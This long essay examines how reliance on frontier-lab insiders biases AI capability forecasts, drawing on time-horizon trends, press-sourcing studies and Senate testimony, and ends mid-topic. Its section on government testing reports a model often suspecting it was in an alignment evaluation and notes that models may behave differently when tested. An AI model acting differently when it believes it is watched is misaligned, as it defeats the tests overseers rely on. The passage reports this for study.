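# How reliance on frontier lab insiders as sources biases AI capability forecasts

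## Lab insiders as sources, and two ways a forecast can go wrong

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time; in 2026 the leading examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies keep much of their work unpublished, so outsiders who want to know what AI systems will do in two or five years often turn to insiders, meaning executives, employees and people who recently left, who have or recently had access to that work. An insider may use a model months before the public hears of it. Many insiders also own shares in the company they describe and work among colleagues who have bet on the same methods. Whether and how forecasts that rely on insiders go wrong matters to anyone who plans around future AI, especially governments.

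### What a capability forecast is

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, not revenue or jobs. It needs a test that somebody can run when the date comes, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of grading them. Any one benchmark tests only a narrow range of abilities, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale for comparing models over time. "Some model will score 190 on the index by December 2027" is a capability forecast, but it doesn't predict how useful that model will be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

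METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, uses a measure with a more natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on LessWrong, lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes the difficulty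 of a task in human hours, not how long the model works, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Simple arithmetic turns a trend in such a measure into a forecast. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the leading models at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take a little under four years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, which would shorten the forecast to just over two years.

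The arithmetic is only as reliable as the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

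In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3 hours among the public, and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

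### Anchoring on a source

Forecasters anchor on a source when they start from its figure and adjust it, usually by too little. A forecaster who reads that a lab expects some system in 2028 and cautiously predicts 2030 has anchored on the lab despite disagreeing with it. The forecaster has also adopted the lab's assumptions about what the system will look like, how it will be built and which companies might build it, perhaps without ever thinking about them.

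Forecasters can decide how far a source should move a forecast by using a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives some advance a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a chief executive would announce the advance as imminent with probability 0.9 when it is coming and 0.6 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5, and the announcement raises the chance only to 27%. If a measurement would come out favourable with probability 0.9 when the advance is coming and 0.1 when it is not, the ratio is 9, and a favourable result raises the chance to 69%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, applies much the same reasoning to the alarm that followed an inside look at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that the news that inside data showed fast progress should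 not have changed anyone's view much, because people with access had been saying so loudly for some time.

### Six kinds of insider evidence

Statements from lab insiders vary widely in quality as evidence. Executives' public predictions are among the weakest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence" and a beginning point, as The Decoder reported. Nobody can check this remark, because it gives no measure or date. Confident talk helps a company raise money, hire and sell, and the speaker faces few consequences if a prediction fails quietly. Some executive statements do carry legal risk. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before it sold shares to the public, told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Investors can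 sue over a false statement in such a filing, but they can also sue over an omitted risk, which pushes lawyers towards listing every risk they can think of.

A roadmap is a lab's stated plan of what it will build and by when. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone can see when the date has passed, but it is harder to tell whether the company has met the goal if the company itself defines the goal, measures the results and publishes the grade. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that this happened with an earlier milestone. A roadmap attracts staff and partners, but it also tells competitors where the lab is heading, and a missed date is more embarrassing than a vague boast.

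Internal measurements can be far more informative, but outsiders can check them only by invitation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but only OpenAI holds the records behind that number. Anthropic gave METR access. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an eleven-week arrangement that included about fifteen staff interviews and no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when the data included models from all developers. Readers cannot redo most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic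 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

The Anthropic case suggests that labs do not always shade their internal numbers upwards. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report it called a figure above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two texts and adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A high figure impresses investors, but it can also trigger a company's own safety commitments and bring in regulators. Internal data can also indicate lower capabilities than outside projections do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI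 and Google measured on their own research work, at 80% success, with those implied by public benchmark scores, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times too long. Part of that gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which is rare for work inside a company.

Nobody can check what a lab employee says in private, and the employee may lose their job by saying it to the wrong person. But an engineer talking to a friend has no audience to impress, which is a reason to give the remark some weight. Private remarks are still subject to a selection effect, because people who join a lab already differ from those who don't. The Decoder mentions a growing number of AI researchers who regard language models, the big labs' approach, as a dead end, and such researchers are unlikely to apply for jobs there. A hundred sincere employees may therefore provide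 rather less evidence than a hundred independent opinions would. Some private impressions concern changes that others could count. For example, OpenAI's researchers say that coding agents are good at fixing internal infrastructure, and OpenAI reports that attendance at several teams' help sessions has declined.

A leak is a document, score or remark that reaches outsiders without the company's permission. A reporter can sometimes confirm that a leak is genuine, but few people outside the company can tell an abandoned draft from a current plan. Leakers risk dismissal and a lawsuit, so they presumably think the matter is important or have a grudge. Management approves some apparent leaks, which are then anonymous predictions by executives.

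Former employees sometimes publish whole scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, from April 2025, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. A former employee can speak more freely than a current one and may gain readers and influence from a striking story, but risks being publicly wrong. Their inside knowledge also goes out of date. The advantage of a scenario is that anyone can test it. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, another reader replied that one of the curves behind *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. But testing has not produced agreement. In November 2026 Mowshowitz, based on METR's work at Anthropic, judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam found that same month that it overstated the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold.

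### Timing error and origin error

Those disputes are all about dates. A forecast has a timing error if it is wrong about when a capability arrives, and an origin error if it is wrong about who produces the capability or by what method. It can have either error without the other.

Suppose that in January 2027 an adviser tells a government that by the end of 2028 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will have a model that completes month-long software projects four times out of five. The adviser has read three roadmaps and talked to a dozen lab employees. In November 2028, a seventy-person firm in Busan releases such a model for anyone to download, having trained it with a method that none of the three labs had pursued. The forecast has no timing error, but it has an origin error because the model came from none of the labs it named.

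On this advice, the government passed a law that requires the three companies to hand over each new model for inspection sixty days before release, and it hired the inspectors. The inspectors now have every document the three companies owe them, but they have no authority over the newcomer's model, which is the one that matters. If the adviser had named the right companies but missed the date by two years, the inspectors would have sat idle or started late. Either would be a problem, and a late start could be dangerous, but the legislature could fix it by changing a date. Fixing the origin error requires a different law, and perhaps an agreement with another country. A law that covers any company above a certain amount of computing power, rather than three named companies, would help if the newcomer trains in the usual way, but it would fail if the new method needs much less computing power.

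Common ways of scoring forecasts do not capture any of this. The panellists who predicted METR's 80% horizon for the end of 2026 were predicting the best score by any model, so expecting that score from the wrong company would not count against them. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases.

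### Open-weight models and discontinuities

The imaginary Busan firm released an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can do that with weights that thousands of people have copied. The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match a level the best closed models have reached. A long lag gives a government that watches only the leading closed labs a warning period before a capability spreads, but that period disappears if the lag is short or an open-weight developer reaches the capability first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, brought this possibility to public attention.

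A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend implied. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the jump in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By this method, nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that share is something like an upper bound on how common they are across trends in general.

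Progress can follow a gradual trend even when forecasters are badly wrong about where it will come from. In 2012, a University of Toronto team won a major image-recognition contest with a program called AlexNet. AI Impacts compared its error rate with results from the previous two years of the contest and did not find a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone extending the trend would not have been far off on the score, but could not have learned from it that the winning program would come from Toronto or use a neural network. Recent frontier models have not clearly broken the trend either. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release and found that it solved some tasks no public model had solved, but that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

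### Four views on what to do with insiders

Some argue that forecasters should trust insiders because insiders see new systems first. Others argue that forecasters should discount their claims, because the people who join and stay at frontier labs, and who profit from the labs' success, lean towards optimistic predictions. A third view is that forecasters should look beyond insiders, because the labs are incumbents, firms that already lead a technology when a new one appears, and incumbents tend to overlook the rivals and methods that may displace them. A fourth is that forecasters should ignore who is speaking and extend the measured trends.

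## How much journalists, forecasters and policymakers rely on lab sources

The choice between these views matters more the more people rely on insiders. Researchers have measured this reliance best for newspapers, by counting who appears in articles about AI. But they group the frontier labs with the rest of the technology industry, including chipmakers, start-ups and any company selling an AI product.

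### Who newspapers quote

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a December 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry accounted for 33% of unique sources, and academics for 17%. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), presents the 33% as the share of articles based on industry sources. But the team's 2019 follow-up for the Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, and Nielsen's 2024 essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, both give it as the share of unique sources. If "unique" means that an executive who appeared in ten articles counted once, then 33% understates how often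 readers met industry voices.

"Industry" was a broad category in that coverage. The products included running shoes and sex robots, and a quote from a shoe company's marketing director has little bearing on AI capability forecasts.

In a follow-up on the academics, the researchers counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in each of the UK and the US up to September 2019. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations, so some of the academics in the 2018 count probably had industry ties too. Technology companies had also been hiring famous professors, so fame may have led to the industry job rather than the other way round. Journalists whom the team interviewed mentioned tight deadlines and a steady stream of press releases, and one tabloid reporter described reworking quotes that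 other journalists had gathered. When articles reuse a remark in this way, five of them provide about as much evidence as one.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a much higher figure more recently. In a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The two studies cover different countries and count different things, and Barakat gives no sample size, so they don't show that reliance on industry doubled between 2018 and 2024. More relevant to forecasts, the experts quoted on what a particular technology could do typically came from the industry. Experts from elsewhere typically appeared as sceptics, and one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

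For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three quarters of the articles cited someone who currently worked for a company, 64% cited an expert with no company tie, and many did both. Former company employees appeared in 15% of the articles, and activists in only eight articles. These figures suggest that elite American newspapers relied heavily on industry sources before ChatGPT but usually cited other sources too.

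All of this evidence is old by the standards of the field. The largest count runs to 2024 and covers 37,954 articles from eight leading newspapers in Italy, Spain, the UK and the US. Economic actors appear in roughly 85% of them, but this is a generous measure. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026) instructed a language model to extract every organisation an article mentioned, whether or not anyone from it spoke (*Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*). British and American newspapers gave noticeably more space to academics, campaign groups and trade unions than Italian and Spanish ones did, mainly because they more often published stories with several sources.

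Two newer national studies suggest the same pattern, but neither establishes how large the share is now. The Hermes Center's *Media Representation of AI in Italy* (2026) finds that Italian coverage strongly favours economic and technological elites, especially the big technology companies, and overlooks critics. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) describes coverage that was mostly positive, though not uncritical, and recommends that journalists use more types of sources.

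### Whether industry sources make coverage optimistic

Vicsek and colleagues also coded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its costs, and compared this with whom the article cited. An "invested" source here is someone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, who can be a university researcher developing it.

| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
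|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that cited only people with a stake were also almost four times as likely as articles that cited only people without one to describe a future better than the present. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring an effect on forecasts.

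The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating police use of face recognition will call civil liberties groups, so the type of story could determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters also add their own criticism. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% in the *New York Times* focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. Outright hype was rare in all three papers, and was usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry.

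Other evidence goes against the idea that industry sourcing produces favourable coverage. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had two language models infer the moral of each story. Morals about risk, greed and scepticism were more common in North American articles than in those from the other regions. A third of the North American articles were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15% elsewhere, but so were 41% of North American articles on other subjects. Adjusting for general tone reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5. Most of the caution therefore seems to reflect the general tone of North American newspapers rather than a particular worry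 about AI.

Piper and Pearman did not record who the articles quoted, but their study period includes the months in which Barakat found that two thirds of the people quoted in the *New York Times* came from commercial technology, so heavy industry sourcing coincided with cautious coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* likewise describes a study of three newspapers, in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil, that found coverage between 2020 and 2023 to be more critical than researchers had assumed. Critics of the industry also try to influence reporters. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, from December 2025, describes critics and allies of the industry competing over how the press portrays AI.

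An article's tone is a poor guide to the timelines it conveys. An executive who warns that dangerous AI is two years away sounds gloomy but is also predicting rapid progress. A reader could come away from an article quoting that warning frightened of the labs and still accept their dates.

### How a number from OpenAI spread

A later correction makes it easier to trace how a figure spread through the press. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion, meaning revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. In October, Axios reported a figure $20 billion lower in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Its sources said the higher figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. As a hypothetical example, if a customer pays $100 for OpenAI's models through a cloud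 company that keeps $20, one method counts $100 and the other $80. Neither figure is a lie, but a reader who compares last month's $80 with this month's $100 will see growth that did not happen.

This error was about revenue and has no direct bearing on what OpenAI's models could do. It is relevant because the number spread without its definition. Capability figures can lose their definitions just as easily, for instance when a headline gives a model's time horizon but leaves out the success rate.

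Reporters and investors also go back to revenue figures, which they mostly don't do with capability claims. The correction came within weeks, and in November The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* gave a quarterly total that implies an average pace of about $40 billion a year. In Straight Arrow News' 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting. By the time anyone could tell whether a product worked as described, reporters have usually moved on to the next one. Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, adds in the same article that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. If they are right, an insider's prediction gets much more press attention when it is made than when it can be checked.

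### What US senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's counts differ. In the text, ten of sixteen participants are from industry, while the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them solely in the technology industry. Another five have a past or partial tie to the industry, including Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus and prominent critic of the labs' approach. Industry's share of the 21 witnesses is therefore fewer than half if those five are excluded and 13 if they are all counted.

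Frontier lab insiders were an even smaller group. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei testified to the senators as the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The last hearing, titled *Insiders' Perspectives*, included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board.

Leach identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. The insider was more careful than the senator in this case, and a policy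 based on Blumenthal's version would have made an error about timing that Altman's statement did not contain. The largest figure came from an academic, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who valued human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion.

Another shared assumption was that nobody can stop AI's development. Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen, although Russell and another witness, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for one. The last assumption was that American companies advance American values and that the country must protect its lead. This could encourage an origin error, since a legislator who takes that lead for granted has less reason to ask who else might develop the same capabilities. The senators were aware of foreign rivals, though, and Chris Coons said he worried about AI built to reinforce the Chinese system.

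It is harder to show that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Leach groups statements into themes and quotes representative examples, but does not count how often senators agreed or objected. Sometimes the senator spoke before the witness. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The image is so common that both men could have picked it up anywhere. Blumenthal also said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, a capability forecast of sorts, but Leach does not establish where he got it.

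Companies also review the expert reports that governments read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, lists 18 companies among its reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists about thirty civil society bodies, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Reviewers comment on a draft but do not write it, so the labs had a chance to correct the text, but the list does not show how much they changed it.

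### What governments can test for themselves

Officials depend less on what companies tell them if they can use a model before the public does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, described its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The institute could find this out without taking Anthropic's word for it. But a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, which can limit what such tests show.

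In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Whether the framework is really voluntary is disputed. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the result amounts to licensing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. So far it has changed little for journalists and independent forecasters, who still have only the companies' statements and whatever they can measure after release.

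Even for officials, 30 days is a short head start on a forecast that looks two years ahead. With early access, they see a finished model but not the developer's plans for the next one, although a government that tests every release the same way will build its own trend line. It can test only the models that developers hand over, which would not have included the one from the imaginary firm in Busan.

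### What moves forecasters

Nobody seems to have counted forecasters' sources as researchers have counted newspapers', though individual forecasters sometimes explain what changed their minds. Lab staff also take part in forecasting directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes people from frontier AI companies alongside academics, economists and policy specialists.

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast that often features lab executives and researchers. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any human expert, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

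Years of conversation with insiders had evidently not convinced Patel of a short timeline, and published proofs did more to persuade him. Much of that mathematics came from the labs' own models, so Patel was still relying on the labs in one sense, but mathematicians can check a proof themselves or with software, without trusting whoever found it. A correct proof of a hard theorem is therefore much stronger evidence than a confident interview. The labs still choose which results to publish, though, and outsiders rarely learn how many problems the same model failed to solve or how much help it had.

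Patel is only one case, and people are not always right about what persuaded them. But the case illustrates why counting quotations cannot settle whether insiders bias forecasts. A forecaster may read lab executives every day and give them little weight, or may quote nobody and still have started from a date in a lab's roadmap. Most of the articles in these studies also contain no forecast that could be biased. Vicsek and colleagues found that 90% of the articles they read were mainly about the present. Detecting anchoring would take a different kind of study. For example, researchers could ask forecasters for a date, show a lab's prediction to a random half of them, and then ask everyone again.

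## The case for trusting insiders: they see new systems first

People inside the labs saw some of the mathematics that changed Patel's mind before Patel did. This head start is the main argument for trusting insiders, because an outsider can reason carefully about every published model and still not know about one that a lab finished last month.

A head start adds little while progress keeps to a steady trend, because an outsider can extend the trend by a few months and make much the same forecast. It becomes valuable when the pace changes. Suppose the 50% time horizon of the best models has been doubling every seven months, and a new training method shortens that to four. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold at the old pace and 64-fold at the new one. An outsider who hasn't noticed the change will forecast a time horizon about six times too short, while an insider who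 watched the new method work has a chance of getting it right.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates how much of a head start insiders have. Buck, who drafted the post with Anders as editor, judges that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab would be as useful as learning now everything Buck would otherwise know in 2.5 months. When Buck informally polled lab employees, their median answer was similar, but Buck would like somebody to run a proper survey.

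How much someone learns by joining a lab depends on what they already know. Buck follows the published research, hears the rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. A reporter or civil servant without those contacts would presumably learn more. New employees don't learn everything, either, because labs keep some projects secret from their own staff. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Employees also learn mainly about their own company, and the interesting news may be at a competitor.

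The estimate also concerns information that would help make AI go well, rather than forecasting skill. Buck ranks knowledge of safety practice first, such as how labs shape a model's character and whether their managers would decide well under pressure. This knowledge is of little use for predicting when a model will complete month-long software projects. Buck ranks knowledge of capabilities second and knowledge of algorithms last, and doubts that lab staff now learn about capabilities much faster than outsiders do, since competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. The 2.5 months is therefore one well-informed researcher's judgment about safety, and the figure could be lower for capability forecasts alone.

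Even taken at face value, a 2.5-month head start is a modest advantage in normal times. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(2.5/4), or about 1.5, in that time. For a two-year forecast, the head start covers about a tenth of the period. The case for trusting insiders therefore has to rest on the occasions when they learned something that forecasters could not have extrapolated from trends.

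### Models, methods and failures

Insiders have known about new systems months before the public on several occasions. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, about seven months before releasing it, as Buck and Anders recount. Buck would have liked to know during those months how much more intelligent it was than expected. OpenAI kept o1 secret for longer. This model, trained to reason at length before answering, was much better than earlier models in some areas. It existed inside the company, under the name Q*, by November 2023, and OpenAI released it ten months later, in September 2024. Anyone who used public models to forecast mathematics scores in the spring of 2024 therefore lacked data on the most relevant model.

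Lab staff can often tell that a model will be strong before it is finished. They track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. OpenAI's curve goes back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, so outsiders saw the earliest data about four years late. Loss is only a partial guide, though, because it leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

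Labs can also keep methods private. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it. They could see that the same computing power would soon produce a better model, and an outsider using the older formulas would have forecast too little progress.

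Failed experiments are even harder for outsiders to learn about, since researchers seldom publish them, and knowing about them can lengthen a forecaster's timelines rather than shorten them. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before others that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. At least one published scenario of rapid AI progress had partly relied on such gains. An outsider who could have asked the right person at OpenAI would have moved their forecast later.

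Labs occasionally describe their failures. In August 2026, Anthropic explained how an unreleased research version of Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which worked on the problem in much more depth. Outsiders learned of both the success and the failures, but they couldn't repeat the attempt because they didn't have the model. A commenter on Buck and Anders' post made a similar point about lab jobs in general, arguing that someone who can run experiments learns more from them than someone who only receives the results.

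Another commenter described a much longer head start, saying that people inside a lab are already thinking about and working on a research direction years before the lab knows it will succeed. This would give insiders a list of candidates for the next breakthrough, although the commenter added that some of the ideas never work and that labs neglect others that turn out to be important. The list would help avoid origin errors only if the breakthrough came from that lab.

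Insiders can also know a model well and misjudge what happens after its release. According to Buck, ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised even the people who built it. Buck had talked to similar chatbots beforehand and was surprised too. They misjudged public demand rather than what the model could do. Employees of American labs were surprised by the capabilities of DeepSeek V3, but that was another company's model.

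### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

Internal productivity data could reveal a change of pace before any new model does, because research should speed up before models improve. Some of this data is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, and Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

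A success rate is more informative. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks that staff had handed to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures by task length:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

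By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. An outsider could not have learned this from public benchmarks. Naam found that these benchmarks also overstate the length of research task a model can handle, so a forecaster who trusted OpenAI's own figures would have given a lower estimate of current abilities than one who relied on the benchmarks.

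But the mix of tasks changed between March and October, which makes the trend harder to read. In a hypothetical example, agents succeed on 50% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout the year. If a third of the tasks that researchers hand over in March are easy, the overall success rate is about 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over 90% easy tasks in October, the rate rises to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. Real differences between types of task are even wider. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Better delegation probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but nobody without OpenAI's records can say how much it explains.

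OpenAI also asked its staff how much they valued the agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of the people on their team to have frontier agents for three months. But insiders may be poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) concluded in May that a similar staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

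The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment. If AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, that could change the trend in capabilities, and outsiders cannot detect this contribution by testing the finished models.

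Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Claude supplies some of the ratings behind this figure, which makes it weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs such numbers because it cannot otherwise see what happens inside the labs.

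### From discovery to publication

Judging by GPT-4 and o1, labs keep important results private for most of a year, but more recent delays have been much shorter. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally, although it had no plan at the time to release it. OpenAI's task data for October came out on November 18.

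The clearest case comes from theoretical computer science, where AI models at two labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes up to 2^n steps. The hypothesis said that any method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly depended on it.

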